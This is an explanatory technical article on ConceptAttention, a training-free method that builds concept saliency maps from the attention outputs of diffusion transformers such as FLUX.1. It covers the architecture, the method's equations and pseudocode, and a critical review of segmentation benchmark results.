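# Concept saliency maps from the attention outputs of diffusion transformers

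## What happens inside a diffusion transformer?

A concept saliency map is a grid of scores covering an image for one named concept, such as "dog" or "sky". The scores are high where the concept appears and low elsewhere. Researchers compute these maps, without extra training, from the internal vectors of text-to-image generators called diffusion transformers, which turn a written description (the prompt) into a picture. A diffusion transformer starts from random noise and removes it step by step using a transformer, the kind of network that also underlies large language models. FLUX.1, which Black Forest Labs released in August 2024, and Stability AI's Stable Diffusion 3 both work this way. According to *TIDE* (2026), most of the current leading text-to-image models share the design of Stable Diffusion 3.

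Helbling, Meral and colleagues (2025) found in *ConceptAttention* that the attention outputs of diffusion transformers, which are a set of vectors, give sharper saliency maps than the attention weights that earlier methods used. Both terms refer to steps in the model's computation, which are easiest to explain by following one image through it.

### From pixels to patches and back

A separate network, the autoencoder, first compresses a photograph of a dog on grass into a smaller grid called the latent. The transformer works with this latent instead of the pixels. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (Esser, Kulal and colleagues, 2024) describes Stable Diffusion 3, in which each side shrinks by a factor of eight and each cell of the latent holds 16 numbers, compared with three per pixel. If the photograph is 512 pixels on each side, its 786,432 numbers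 become 65,536.

Next the model groups the cells into two-by-two squares called patches, and a learned linear layer turns the 64 numbers in each patch into one long vector. FLUX.1 uses the same sizes. *MotifFlow* (2026) reports that a 512-pixel image becomes 32 × 32 = 1,024 patches, each covering 16 × 16 pixels. This grid sets the resolution of any map that has one score per patch, so a leash five pixels wide cannot get its own score.

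Noise enters by a simple mixing rule. If $x_0$ is the clean latent and $\epsilon$ is random noise of the same shape, the noisy latent at time $t$ is

$$z_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,\epsilon .$$

At $t=0$ the latent is clean, at $t=1$ it is pure noise, and halfway it is an equal mixture. During training, the network receives $z_t$, the time $t$ and a caption, and learns to predict the velocity $\epsilon - x_0$, which points from the image towards the noise. To generate an image, the sampler starts from pure noise and steps backwards along the predicted velocity $v$, so that $z_{t-\Delta} = z_t - \Delta\,v$. Models that use this straight-line scheme are called rectified-flow models.

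If the network predicted the velocity perfectly, subtracting all of it from pure noise would give exactly $x_0$ in one step. But pure noise contains no information about which picture should come out, so the best prediction at that point leads to an average of many possible pictures. The sampler therefore takes a small step, runs the network again on the slightly cleaner latent, and repeats. *MotifFlow* uses 20 steps. One variant, FLUX.1-schnell, was trained further to need only a few steps, or even one. After the last step, the autoencoder's decoder turns the patches back into pixels.

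A diffusion transformer can also process a real photograph. A researcher encodes the photograph, adds noise by the mixing rule and passes it through the transformer, which computes the same kinds of internal vectors as when it generates an image. Researchers can therefore test the model's saliency maps on photographs with hand-drawn outlines.

### Tokens and joint attention

A transformer processes tokens, units of input that are each represented by a vector. The image tokens are the patches, and the text tokens are words or fragments of words. Black Forest Labs published the code of FLUX.1 without a full technical description, and *Demystifying Flux Architecture* (Greenberg, 2025) reconstructs the design from that code. FLUX.1 processes the prompt with two ready-made text encoders. T5, a language model from Google, produces a vector called a text embedding for each of up to 512 text tokens.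 CLIP, an OpenAI model that learned to match pictures with captions, produces a single vector for the whole prompt. Linear layers then convert the T5 vectors and the patches to vectors of the same length, 3,072 numbers.

The model adds the CLIP vector to a vector for the time $t$, and the sum controls how each block rescales and shifts its tokens. Part of the prompt's influence therefore reaches the image without passing through attention between words and patches, so a map of that attention cannot show it.

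Attention is the step in which tokens exchange information. The model multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The query of one token, compared with the key of another, determines how much the first token takes from the second, and the value is what it takes. In joint attention the model stacks the text tokens (T) and the image tokens (I) into one sequence, so that every token can draw on every other:

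$$Q=[Q_T;\,Q_I],\qquad K=[K_T;\,K_I],\qquad V=[V_T;\,V_I],$$

$$A=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right),\qquad O=AV .$$

Here $d$ is the length of a query vector. The softmax turns each row of scores into positive numbers that sum to one. These are the attention weights, the entries of $A$. The rows of $O$ are the attention outputs. *Restoring Semantic Fidelity for Training-Free High-Resolution Image Generation in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) writes the same operation for a single token $i$ as $o_i=\sum_j a_{ij}v_j$, so each token's output is a weighted sum of the values of all text and image tokens.

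Suppose a patch attends to only two tokens, with scores of 2 and 0 after the division by $\sqrt{d}$. The softmax turns these scores into weights of 0.88 and 0.12, so the patch's output is 0.88 times the first token's value vector plus 0.12 times the second's. Each weight is a single number giving one token's share of the output, which is a vector that mixes content from both tokens.

In practice, attention runs many times in parallel, in "heads" that each have their own queries, keys and values. FLUX.1 has 24 heads with vectors of 128 numbers each, which together make up the 3,072. The model joins the heads' results and applies one more linear layer, the output projection, before it adds anything to the tokens' running vectors. Helbling and colleagues' paper and *Seg4Diff* (2025), a study of segmentation with the same family of models, both use "attention output" to mean the vector before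 this projection.

*Seg4Diff* also divides the matrix $A$ into four parts, according to which kind of token draws information and which kind supplies it: image from image, image from text, text from image, and text from text. A 512-pixel image with a full-length prompt has 1,536 tokens, so each head in each block computes about 2.4 million weights. Only two of the parts link words to patches, and how much a patch draws from the word "dog" can differ from how much "dog" draws from that patch. A raw attention map is made directly from the weights and can use either part. *Seg4Diff* uses how much patches draw from words, while the raw maps that Helbling and colleagues take as a baseline use how much words draw from patches.

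### Dual-stream and single-stream blocks

The transformer consists of many repeated blocks, and attention is one component of each. Stable Diffusion 3 consists of dual-stream blocks, which keep separate running representations of text and image and use separate weights for each because, as Esser and colleagues argue, text and image embeddings are "conceptually quite different". The two streams exchange information only in joint attention. Afterwards, a small feed-forward network in each stream processes every token individually.

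FLUX.1 begins with dual-stream blocks and then switches to single-stream blocks, in which the text and image tokens form one sequence and the same weights process both. Single-stream blocks also run attention and the feed-forward network in parallel on the same input, rather than one after the other as in dual-stream blocks. *FLUX.1 Kontext* (Batifol, Diagne and colleagues, 2025) reports that, at the end, the model discards the text tokens and decodes only the image tokens.

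FLUX.1 has 19 dual-stream blocks, although Helbling and colleagues give the number as 18. Greenberg found 19 in the source code, and both *ReFlex* (2025) and *MotifFlow* report 19 dual-stream blocks followed by 38 single-stream ones. Hugging Face's *FluxTransformer2DModel* documentation lists the same numbers as the defaults in Diffusers, an open-source library for running image generators. The 18 may come from an old mistake on that page, which in September 2024 listed 19 in the code signature but described the default as 18 a few lines further down.

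The difference matters for reproducing the published maps. Helbling and colleagues average over the last ten of what they count as 18 layers. Anyone who numbers the blocks from 1 to 18 would average over blocks 9 to 18 and miss the actual last block, the 19th. The block count is also specific to FLUX.1, whose variants all share one architecture. Its successor, FLUX.2, has 8 dual-stream and 48 single-stream blocks by default, according to the software reference of Modular, an AI infrastructure company.

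### DAAM and the older generators

A saliency map scores each location in an image by its connection to something of interest, often a classifier's decision. The usual ways to make one are to compute how the output changes with small changes in the input (a gradient), or to alter the input and observe the result. Tang, Liu and colleagues (2022) considered both methods for Stable Diffusion in *What the DAAM* and rejected them. Gradients would need a separate backward pass for every pixel at every denoising step. In their pilot experiments, even slight changes to the prompt produced a significantly different image, so there was no fixed image to explain.

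DAAM (diffusion attentive attribution maps) builds its maps from attention weights. Stable Diffusion 2 used a U-Net, a convolutional network that shrinks the latent in stages and then enlarges it again. Text enters a U-Net through cross-attention, where the image positions supply the queries and the text tokens supply the keys and values, so information flows only from text to image. Each cross-attention layer therefore contains a grid of weights over the image for every word. DAAM collects these grids from all layers, heads and denoising steps, enlarges them to the size of the image and adds them up for each word. The prompt "monkey with hat walking" gives one map for "monkey", one for "hat" and one for "walking". To turn a map into a yes-or-no mask, DAAM keeps the pixels that reach a set fraction of the map's maximum, for example 0.4.

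*Attention Dynamics in Diffusion Models* (2026) still uses DAAM as its baseline for attribution, but warns that attention maps "are not ground-truth object masks". With DAAM, Tang and colleagues wanted to find which parts of an image a word influences most, but for nouns they tested whether the maps outlined the right object. A map could pass that test without showing where the word has the most influence.

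Cross-attention also makes it easy to test words that are not in the prompt. Every layer of a U-Net receives the same text vectors, so a researcher can encode a new word, multiply its vector by a layer's key matrix and compare the result with the image queries, without affecting the generation. *Selective Aggregation of Attention Maps Improves Diffusion-Based Visual Interpretation* (2026) describes a procedure of this kind, which runs a list of concept words through each head to find which heads respond to which concepts.

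Joint attention removes this convenience. Text tokens and patches now draw on each other, so the text vectors change from block to block. *Rare Text Semantics Were Always There in Your Diffusion Transformer* (2025) identifies this change as what distinguishes these models from U-Nets, and *Untwisting RoPE* (2026) likewise describes a two-way exchange in every layer. By the tenth block, the vector for "dog" has been mixed nine times with the patches and the other words. A fresh T5 vector for "cat" has not, so it can't be fairly compared with the patches at that depth. Adding "cat" to the prompt would pass it through all the blocks, but the patches would also draw on it, which would change the image. Helbling and colleagues describe being limited to the words of the prompt as the key limitation of raw attention maps in diffusion transformers.

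Designers chose joint attention over the simpler cross-attention because it produces better images. Esser and colleagues trained both kinds of transformer on the same captioned images, and the joint-attention version with separate weights for text and images did significantly better.

### Measuring a map against an outline

Researchers usually test a map by comparing it with a mask in which a person has marked the object. They turn the map's scores into a prediction, for instance by labeling every patch that scores above a threshold as "object", and count how often the prediction agrees with the mask. This is zero-shot segmentation if the method was not trained on such masks.

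Suppose an image has 100 patches, of which 20 show a dog. The map marks 25 patches as dog, and 18 of these are right. It misses 2 dog patches, wrongly marks 7 background patches and correctly leaves 73 unmarked. Pixel accuracy, the share of correct labels, is (18 + 73)/100, or 91%. This is less impressive than it looks, because a map that marked nothing would still score 80%, since 80 of the 100 patches are background.

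Intersection over union (IoU) is a stricter measure. For each class, it divides the number of patches that the prediction and the mask share by the number that belong to either. This gives 18/27, about 0.67, for the dog and 73/82, about 0.89, for the background. The mean of the two (mIoU) is about 0.78. The map that marks nothing gets 0 for the dog and 0.80 for the background, so its mIoU is 0.40.

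Papers differ in what they average. Tang and colleagues average over pairs of predicted and true masks, one pair for each noun, and don't score the background separately. The map in the example would score 0.67 in their evaluation and 0.78 in one that includes the background.

Accuracy and mIoU both depend on the threshold. Mean average precision (mAP) needs no threshold because it uses only the ranking of the patches by score. We sort the patches from highest to lowest score and, at each true dog patch, compute the fraction of patches up to and including that one that are dog. The average of these fractions is the average precision, and mAP is its mean over a test set.

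Suppose the two missed dog patches in the example rank directly after the 25 marked ones. The average precision is about 0.97 if the 18 correct patches rank above the 7 wrong ones, and about 0.55 if the 7 wrong ones rank first. The predicted mask, accuracy and mIoU are the same in both cases.

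## How does ConceptAttention make a map for a word?

ConceptAttention avoids the fixed vocabulary of raw attention maps by adding an extra token to the model for each word the user wants to map. These concept tokens pass through the same layers as the prompt and receive information from the image, without affecting the image or the prompt. In each layer, a concept token's attention output is its concept vector. Comparing this vector with the attention outputs of all the image patches produces the map for the word.

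Helbling and colleagues published two versions of the ConceptAttention paper. The February 2025 preprint tests only FLUX.1 and compares ConceptAttention with 11 other methods. The version they presented at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in July 2025 compares it with 15 and also covers other image models and video generation.

### From a word to a concept token

The user first writes a list of concepts, such as "dog", "grass" and "sky". T5, the encoder that also processes the prompt, turns each concept into a vector. These vectors are the starting values of the concept tokens and can be stacked as the rows of a matrix $C$.

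Each concept has to be a single T5 token, because the rest of the algorithm uses one vector per concept. T5 splits longer names into pieces and returns one vector for each. For "hot dog", it would return at least two, and the algorithm would treat them as separate concepts that compete for the same patches. The algorithm has no step for merging them into one map.

For their tests, Helbling and colleagues therefore shortened the class names, so that "Maltese dog" became "dog". That works for outlining the only dog in a picture, but it loses the distinction between breeds. Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026), in *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*, dropped the longer names instead. They study how the concepts in a list affect one another's maps, partly on COCO, a large collection of labelled everyday photographs. Of COCO's 80 object classes, only 53 have names that are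 single T5 tokens, including "cat" and "couch" but not "hot dog".

### One-way attention

Inside each dual-stream block, the concept tokens need queries, keys and values like any other token. ConceptAttention gets them from the matrices that the block already uses for the prompt. If $\hat C$ stands for the concept tokens after normalisation, and $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ for the text stream's three matrices, then

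$$Q_C=\hat C\,W_Q,\qquad K_C=\hat C\,W_K,\qquad V_C=\hat C\,W_V .$$

The method needs no training because the existing text matrices already work for concept tokens, which start out as T5 vectors just as the words of the prompt do.

The concept tokens then draw on the image patches and on one another:

$$O_C=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q_C\,[K_I;\,K_C]^{\top}}{\sqrt d}\right)[V_I;\,V_C].$$

The rows of $O_C$ are the concept vectors. The query for "dog" tends to match the keys of patches that show a dog, so the concept vector for "dog" is mostly a mixture of those patches' values. The concept tokens don't affect the patches or the prompt, which go through ordinary joint attention. The table lists which tokens attend to which.

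| | from patches | from prompt tokens | from concept tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patches draw | yes | yes | no |
| Prompt tokens draw | yes | yes | no |
| Concept tokens draw | yes | no | yes |

Concept tokens don't change the generated image, because of the two "no" entries in the last column. The earlier patch attends to two tokens with scores of 2 and 0, which gives weights of 0.88 and 0.12. Adding a prompt word whose score with this patch is 1 changes the weights to 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24, because the softmax now divides the same total among three tokens. The patch's output changes, then its input to the next block, and so on until the picture is different. A concept token adds no entry to the patch's row of scores, so the weights stay at 0.88 and 0.12, and the model produces the same picture from the same starting noise as it would without the concept tokens.

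A user can therefore make maps for words that aren't in the prompt. For an image from the prompt "A man with flowers", Helbling and colleagues show maps for "suit", "face", "sky", "tree" and "grass" as well as "flowers". The words don't have to name objects. *MMDiff* (Akarken, Kupyn and Rupprecht, 2026) uses the same one-way attention to help predict depth, with "near" and "far" as the concepts. The maps go into a decoder trained on labelled images, together with many other features from the model, so a good depth prediction doesn't by itself mean that the map for "near" covers the near parts of a picture.

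Concept tokens don't attend to the prompt either. If the prompt contains "dog" and the user also lists "dog" as a concept, the concept token can't take information directly from the prompt's "dog" token. The prompt still has some indirect influence, because the patches attend to the prompt in every block and the concept tokens attend to the patches.

Helbling and colleagues had the concept tokens draw on one another because this improved segmentation in their tests. They guess that it lets concepts "repel from each other", so that two related words don't end up with nearly the same vector. It also makes the vector for "dog" depend on what else is on the list.

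The pseudocode of Helbling and colleagues could mislead anyone reimplementing the method, because it multiplies by a "scale" after the softmax instead of before it. Their equations omit the division by $\sqrt d$ everywhere, which is common shorthand. If the scale is the usual $1/\sqrt d$, following the pseudocode literally makes attention much more sharply peaked for the concept tokens than for the prompt tokens and, with 128-dimensional heads, shrinks the resulting concept vectors by a factor of about 11.

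### Keeping the concept tokens up to date

To keep the concept tokens comparable with the patches at every depth, ConceptAttention sends them through every dual-stream block and updates them as the model updates the prompt. After attention, the block applies the text stream's output projection $P$ to the concept vectors and adds the result to the concept tokens:

$$C \leftarrow C+\alpha_1\,(O_C\,P).$$

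The text stream's feed-forward network (MLP) then makes a second update:

$$C \leftarrow C+\alpha_2\,\mathrm{MLP}\big((1+\gamma)\,\mathrm{norm}(C)+\beta\big).$$

Here $\gamma$ rescales the tokens, $\beta$ shifts them, and $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ set how much of each update to add. The text stream's modulation layers produce all four. Every weight in these two formulas was already in the model, as were the query, key and value matrices.

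After the first block, the token for "dog" contains a mixture of values from this picture, and each further block adds more. By the tenth block, the concept vector for "dog" on a photograph of a black poodle differs from the one on a photograph of a golden retriever, so a program can't compute the vector once and reuse it on other images.

This also explains why ConceptAttention has no direct counterpart in the older U-Net generators. Their text tokens have no queries, so no layer computes an attention output for a word. Helbling et al. and Akarken et al. both point out that the method therefore depends on joint attention.

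### From vectors to scores

At this point each block holds an attention output for every patch (the rows of $O_I$) and a concept vector for every concept (the rows of $O_C$). Both are weighted sums of value vectors from the same block, and both have the same length. ConceptAttention takes the dot product of each patch output with each concept vector, and then applies a softmax across the concepts, separately at every patch:

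$$S=\mathrm{softmax}\big(O_I\,O_C^{\top}\big).$$

$S$ has one row per patch and one column per concept. The column for "dog", arranged as a grid, is this block's map for "dog".

Suppose the vectors had two numbers instead of 3,072, and the list contained only "dog", with the concept vector (2, 0), and "grass", with (0, 2). Three patches would score as follows.

| Patch output | Dot product with "dog" | Dot product with "grass" | Dog score | Grass score |
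|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 0.5) | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| (1, 1) | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| (0.2, 1.4) | 0.4 | 2.8 | 0.08 | 0.92 |

The first patch probably shows the dog, the third probably shows grass, and the second could lie on the boundary between them. With two concepts, the score depends only on the difference between the two dot products. A difference of 2 gives a score of 0.88 whether the products are 3 and 1 or 103 and 101.

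The scores are therefore relative to the other words in the list. A patch of sky in the same example might have the output (0.1, −0.9). Its dot product with "dog" is only 0.2, far below the 3.0 of the real dog patch, but its dot product with "grass" is −1.8. The gap is 2 again, so the sky gets a dog score of 0.88. It scores this high, despite having nothing to do with dogs, because it matches "grass" even less and the list has no other words.

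If the list has only one concept, the softmax divides a number by itself, so every patch scores exactly 1 and the map is blank. An implementation can then skip the softmax and show the raw dot products. For their tests, Helbling and colleagues instead add a few fixed concepts such as "background", "grass" and "sky" to the object's name, and Baniecki and colleagues always include "background", "floor", "grass", "tree" and "sky". Patches outside the object can then score high on one of these concepts, which lowers their score for the object.

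On their online demo page, Helbling and colleagues say the maps show the "location and intensity" of concepts. "Intensity" is misleading for a map that has gone through the softmax. A score of 0.9 means that a concept matches that patch much better than the other concepts on the list do, but it may still match the patch poorly.

A dot product depends on the lengths of the vectors as well as their directions. If the concept vector for "grass" were (0, 4) instead of (0, 2), the patch in the middle row with a dog score of 0.50 would have products of 2 with "dog" and 4 with "grass". Its dog score would fall to 0.12, even though both concept vectors would still point in the same directions as before. Dividing each vector by its length would remove this effect, but ConceptAttention uses the plain dot product.

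### Averaging over layers

Each dual-stream block gives its own map, and the last step is to average them:

$$M=\frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{\ell\in L}S^{(\ell)} .$$

$L$ is the set of blocks to include. Helbling and colleagues chose the last ten dual-stream blocks because later blocks segmented better in their tests. Baniecki and colleagues use the same ten, which they number 9 to 18, counting from zero. The map does not use the single-stream blocks.

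Baniecki and colleagues point out that the scores depend on whether the softmax comes before or after averaging across blocks. Suppose that, at some patch, the dot product for "dog" is 4 higher than the one for "grass" in one block and 1 lower in another. Applying the softmax first gives dog scores of 0.98 and 0.27, which average to 0.63. Averaging the dot products first gives a gap of 1.5 and a score of 0.82.

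ConceptAttention applies the softmax in each block before averaging, which limits each block's influence because no softmax value exceeds 1. If the gaps between the concepts' dot products are large, each block's values are close to 0 or 1, and the average is roughly the fraction of blocks in which the concept scored highest. If the dot products are averaged before the softmax, a block with unusually long vectors can outweigh several others. Baniecki and colleagues use this second order in their variant because they recompute the scores for many sublists of concepts, and each sublist then needs only one softmax.

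### The whole procedure

The steps fit into a short piece of pseudocode for a single pass through the network:

```
maps = empty list

for each dual-stream block, in order:
    q_img, k_img, v_img = image_projection(patches)
    q_txt, k_txt, v_txt = text_projection(prompt)
    q_con, k_con, v_con = text_projection(concepts)

    # ordinary joint attention, without the concept tokens
    out_img, out_txt = attention(queries = q_img + q_txt,
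                                 keys    = k_img + k_txt,
                                 values  = v_img + v_txt)

    # concept tokens draw on patches and on one another
    out_con = attention(queries = q_con,
                        keys    = k_img + k_con,
                        values  = v_img + v_con)

    if this block is one of the last ten:
        scores = dot_products(out_img, out_con)
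        add softmax(scores, across concepts) to maps

    patches  = image_update(patches, out_img)
    prompt   = text_update(prompt, out_txt)
    concepts = text_update(concepts, out_con)

return average(maps)
```

The plus signs join lists of tokens end to end, and `attention` includes the division by $\sqrt d$. The variable `out_con` is used only to compute the scores and update the concept tokens, so the concepts cannot affect the patches or the prompt.

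Helbling and colleagues write that the method has "minimal impact" on running time and memory, but give no measurements. A count of the operations supports this claim. With a 512-pixel image and five concepts, each concept token attends to 1,024 patches and the five concept tokens. This adds 5,145 attention weights per head in each block, about 0.2% of the 2.4 million in joint attention. The concept tokens also lengthen the sequence that goes through the projections and feed-forward networks from 1,536 tokens to 1,541.

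The storage overhead is slightly larger. Helbling and colleagues save the patch outputs and concept vectors of every dual-stream block and build the maps at the end. For a 512-pixel image, these are about 60 million numbers per pass, which take up 120 megabytes at two bytes each, compared with 24 gigabytes for the model's 12 billion parameters at the same precision. A program could store less by computing the scores inside each block, as in the pseudocode, and keeping only those.

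### Generated images and photographs

The procedure works in two settings. In the first, the model processes the concept tokens while it generates a picture from a prompt. Each denoising step can produce its own set of maps, so FLUX.1-schnell, the variant that Helbling and colleagues use, can produce about four sets. The concept and prompt tokens start again from their T5 vectors at each step, and only the latent carries over. In the early steps the latent is mostly noise, so an early map marks places in an unfinished picture.

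In the second setting, the user supplies a photograph, and its noised latent goes through the transformer once, together with the concept tokens. The map doesn't use the network's velocity prediction, which would matter for generation. A program could stop after the 19th block, because by then it has computed everything the map needs.

The program has to decide how much noise to add. Helbling and colleagues use timestep 500 out of 1,000, an equal blend of photograph and noise, because a middle level gave the best segmentation. Akarken and colleagues, who also work with FLUX.1, write the mixing rule in the form that older diffusion models use:

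$$x_t=\sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon .$$

At the halfway point, this multiplies both the photograph and the noise by 0.71 instead of 0.5. Their proportions stay the same, but all the numbers are about 1.4 times as large as those a rectified-flow model receives in training at that noise level, so the straight-line rule is the safer choice for FLUX.1.

The noise is also random, so two passes over the same photograph give slightly different maps. Averaging the maps over several draws of noise reduces this variation, but each draw requires its own pass.

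The model takes a prompt as input, but a photograph doesn't come with one. According to Baniecki and colleagues, the original tests used an artificial prompt that named the concepts, in the form "a dog, a tree". In their own main tests, they leave the prompt empty. With the artificial prompt, the patches use information from the words "dog" and "tree" in every block before the comparison with the concept vectors. With an empty prompt, the object names enter only through the concept tokens, so the patch outputs depend only on the photograph and the noise.

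The maps also support different conclusions in the two settings. During generation, the map is built from the same patch outputs that the model uses to produce the picture, so Helbling and colleagues present the maps as insight into how a model "sees" the image it is generating. The model had no part in making a photograph, so the map can only describe how the network represents it.

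## How accurately do the maps outline objects?

Helbling and colleagues first tested ConceptAttention on FLUX.1-schnell with photographs from two collections, and it scored higher than every method they compared it with. A larger test in 2026 reproduced their result for images with several classes, but ConceptAttention scored much lower on benchmarks that required choosing from a long list of classes.

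### One object per image

ImageNet-Segmentation consists of 4,276 photographs from 445 categories, and each photograph shows mainly one central object. For a second test, Helbling and colleagues used Pascal VOC 2012, a standard benchmark with masks for 20 classes, and selected the 930 images that contain only one of those classes.

Both tests give the method the class of the object in the picture, because the concept list consists of the shortened class name and the fixed background concepts. They therefore measure whether a map outlines the object correctly, but not whether the model can recognise it.

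Helbling and colleagues turn a map into a mask by labeling every patch that scores above the image's mean as object. The table gives results in percent, so 71.04 corresponds to 0.71 on the scale of the earlier dog example.

| Method | Model | ImageNet-Seg. mIoU | ImageNet-Seg. mAP | VOC (one class) mIoU | VOC (one class) mAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConceptAttention | FLUX | 71.04 | 90.45 | 76.45 | 90.19 |
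| DINO attention | DINO | 69.44 | 86.12 | 64.33 | 88.90 |
| DAAM | SDXL | 64.56 | 88.79 | 55.95 | 88.34 |
| TransInterp | CLIP | 61.95 | 86.03 | 57.08 | 86.74 |
| Raw attention | FLUX | 59.90 | 87.23 | 54.77 | 89.08 |
| TextSpan | CLIP | 54.50 | 81.61 | 56.24 | 84.79 |

SDXL is a larger U-Net version of Stable Diffusion. DINO is a vision network trained on images without labels or captions. TransInterp and TextSpan both trace CLIP's match between an image and a text back to individual image patches.

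ConceptAttention has the highest score in every column, but on ImageNet-Segmentation it leads DINO by only 1.6 points of mIoU. DINO's map marks whatever stands out, without using a class name. This works well when a picture has one central object.

ConceptAttention's lead over raw FLUX attention depends on the metric. On the VOC images it is 22 points of mIoU but only 1 point of mAP, so the two kinds of map rank the patches about equally well. Most of the difference appears when the scores are turned into a mask, using their mean as the threshold. For example, a map of 100 patches might give a dog's face (5 patches) a score of 1, the rest of the dog (15 patches) 0.06 and the background 0.01. The average precision is 100% because every dog patch scores higher than the background. But the mean is 0.067, so the mask contains only the face. The IoU is 25% for the dog and 84% for the background,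 and the mIoU is 55%. A map with 0.9 on the whole dog and 0.1 elsewhere has a mean of 0.26 and gives a perfect mask. A lower threshold would give the first map a perfect mask too, so part of ConceptAttention's lead may come from using the mean.

The background concepts also matter a great deal. *AnchorDiff* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) tested ConceptAttention on ImageNet-Segmentation with Stable Diffusion 3.5. The mIoU was 58.68 with only the object's name on the list and no softmax, and 72.04 with background concepts and the softmax. The paper notes that suitable background words depend on the scene, since "grass" and "sky" are of little use in a photograph of a kitchen.

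Zhang and Zhang also reran many of the other methods, and some scored far higher than in the original comparison. On ImageNet-Segmentation, DAAM on Stable Diffusion 2 rose from 47.62 to 72.09. DINO hardly changed (69.44 to 69.14), so the two groups probably used the same images and scoring but must have run DAAM differently. DINOv2 with registers, a newer DINO model, scored 73.24. ConceptAttention on FLUX scored 71.04, below both DAAM and DINOv2, so it has no clear advantage on pictures with one central object. On single-class VOC, ConceptAttention scored 76.45, which is higher than the best older method in the rerun (70.79) but lower than AnchorDiff (81.53).

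### Several classes at once

The third original test uses the whole VOC validation set of 1,449 images. Instead of applying a threshold, Helbling and colleagues label each patch with its highest-scoring concept, so the test only works for methods that make a separate map for each class. ConceptAttention reached an mIoU of 51.39, compared with 38.10 for TextSpan, 27.04 for raw FLUX attention and 10.97 for DAAM on SDXL.

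This is a harder test for the raw maps because it requires the scores of different concepts to be comparable. If a method scores "dog" higher than "sofa" on every patch, it will label the sofa as dog, even if each map ranks the patches correctly. ConceptAttention compares all concept vectors with the same patch output, which seems to make its scores more comparable between concepts.

Helbling and colleagues call this the multi-class split, although 930 of its 1,449 images (64%) contain only one class. The rule for making masks also changed, so the fall from 76.45 to 51.39 doesn't measure how much harder it is to separate several objects. The third test probably averages over all 20 classes and the background, so the background, which is usually easy, counts for much less than it does in a two-class score.

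### Six benchmarks

In *MAVISEG*, Chakraborty, Che and colleagues (2026) tested ConceptAttention on VOC and five other benchmarks. They also tested Seg4Diff, which uses attention weights from a selected layer, and several older methods. Their own procedure, also called MAVISEG, refines the maps from either ConceptAttention or Seg4Diff. Their rerun of ConceptAttention on VOC gave an mIoU of 52.7 and a pixel accuracy of 87.7, close to the original 51.39 and 86.99.

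Pascal-Context labels objects and surroundings in photographs from the same pool as VOC. ADE20K covers indoor and outdoor scenes, and Cityscapes covers streets. COCO-Object labels 80 object classes, and COCO-Stuff-27 labels 27 broad categories in the same 5,000 photographs. The table gives mIoU in percent.

| Benchmark | Images | Classes | TextSpan | ConceptAttention | Seg4Diff | ConceptAttention, refined | Seg4Diff, refined |
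|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC | 1,449 | 20 + background | 43.4 | 52.7 | 46.7 | 57.4 | 53.2 |
| Pascal-Context | 5,104 | 59 | 42.1 | 44.6 | 48.4 | 50.6 | 53.8 |
| ADE20K | 2,000 | 150 | 32.4 | 22.2 | 35.0 | 24.6 | 37.3 |
| Cityscapes | 500 | 19 | 23.5 | 19.0 | 26.0 | 23.1 | 29.8 |
| COCO-Object | 5,000 | 80 + background | 30.8 | 31.3 | 31.1 | 33.2 | 35.6 |
| COCO-Stuff-27 | 5,000 | 27 | 27.0 | 30.8 | 29.4 | 35.7 | 33.8 |

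Before refinement, ConceptAttention scores higher than Seg4Diff on VOC, COCO-Object and COCO-Stuff-27 and lower on the other three datasets. Its lead on COCO-Object is only 0.2 points, which is weak evidence of a real difference because the results come from a single random seed. On ADE20K, it trails by almost 13 points.

The two methods run on different generators, ConceptAttention on FLUX-schnell and Seg4Diff on the medium-sized Stable Diffusion 3, so we can't tell from the table which way of reading the model is better. *Seg4Diff* reports results for its method on several generators. On ADE20K, it scored 34.2 with Stable Diffusion 3 and 23.9 with FLUX.1-dev, a close relative of FLUX-schnell. The scores were 26.5 and 17.1 on Cityscapes, and 49.0 and 38.2 on Pascal-Context. With FLUX.1-dev, Seg4Diff is about level with ConceptAttention on ADE20K and below it on the other two datasets, so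 most of ConceptAttention's deficit could come from the generator.

Even after refinement, ConceptAttention is behind TextSpan, narrowly on Cityscapes (23.1 against 23.5) and by much more on ADE20K (24.6 against 32.4), where it only equals DiffSegmenter, a method that uses the much older Stable Diffusion 1.5. Seg4Diff was ahead of TextSpan on both benchmarks before any refinement. The table therefore doesn't support Chakraborty and colleagues' claim that refinement "returns the generative backbone to the front".

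ConceptAttention also does worse on mAP in this comparison than in the original one. On VOC it scores 71.1, below TextSpan (72.7), DAAM (75.7) and Seg4Diff (81.8). DAAM has the higher mAP, but its mIoU on the same images is 5.9. ConceptAttention's strength on VOC is therefore deciding between concepts at each patch, while these three methods are better at ranking the patches for a single concept.

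### How the protocol changes the scores

The method gets more information about each image in advance on some benchmarks than on others. On VOC, the concept list for each image contains only the classes that are in the image and seven background concepts: "background", "floor", "grass", "tree", "sky", "wall" and "road". For an image of a dog on a sofa, the method assigns each patch one of nine concepts, and the patch counts as background if it gets any of those seven. The method can't label the dog as a cat, because "cat" isn't on the list.

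On the other five benchmarks, according to Chakraborty and colleagues, the method chooses from the whole vocabulary for every image. On ADE20K, it must choose between "sofa", "armchair", "chair", "cushion" and 146 other classes for each sofa patch, whether or not the picture contains them. Labelling the sofa as an armchair lowers the IoU of both classes. Some class names, such as "traffic light", are also longer than one token, although ConceptAttention was designed for single-token concepts. Chakraborty and colleagues warn that the choice of protocol "moves the numbers substantially" and that a mismatch is the most likely reason for a failed reproduction. The difference between 52.7 on VOC and 22.2 on ADE20K therefore reflects the extra information provided on VOC as well as the harder scenes in ADE20K.

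Scores also depend heavily on whether background counts as a class. *Seg4Diff* reports 89.2 on VOC and 62.0 on COCO-Object without background. With background included, the MAVISEG comparison reports about half those scores for the same method and generator (46.7 and 31.1).

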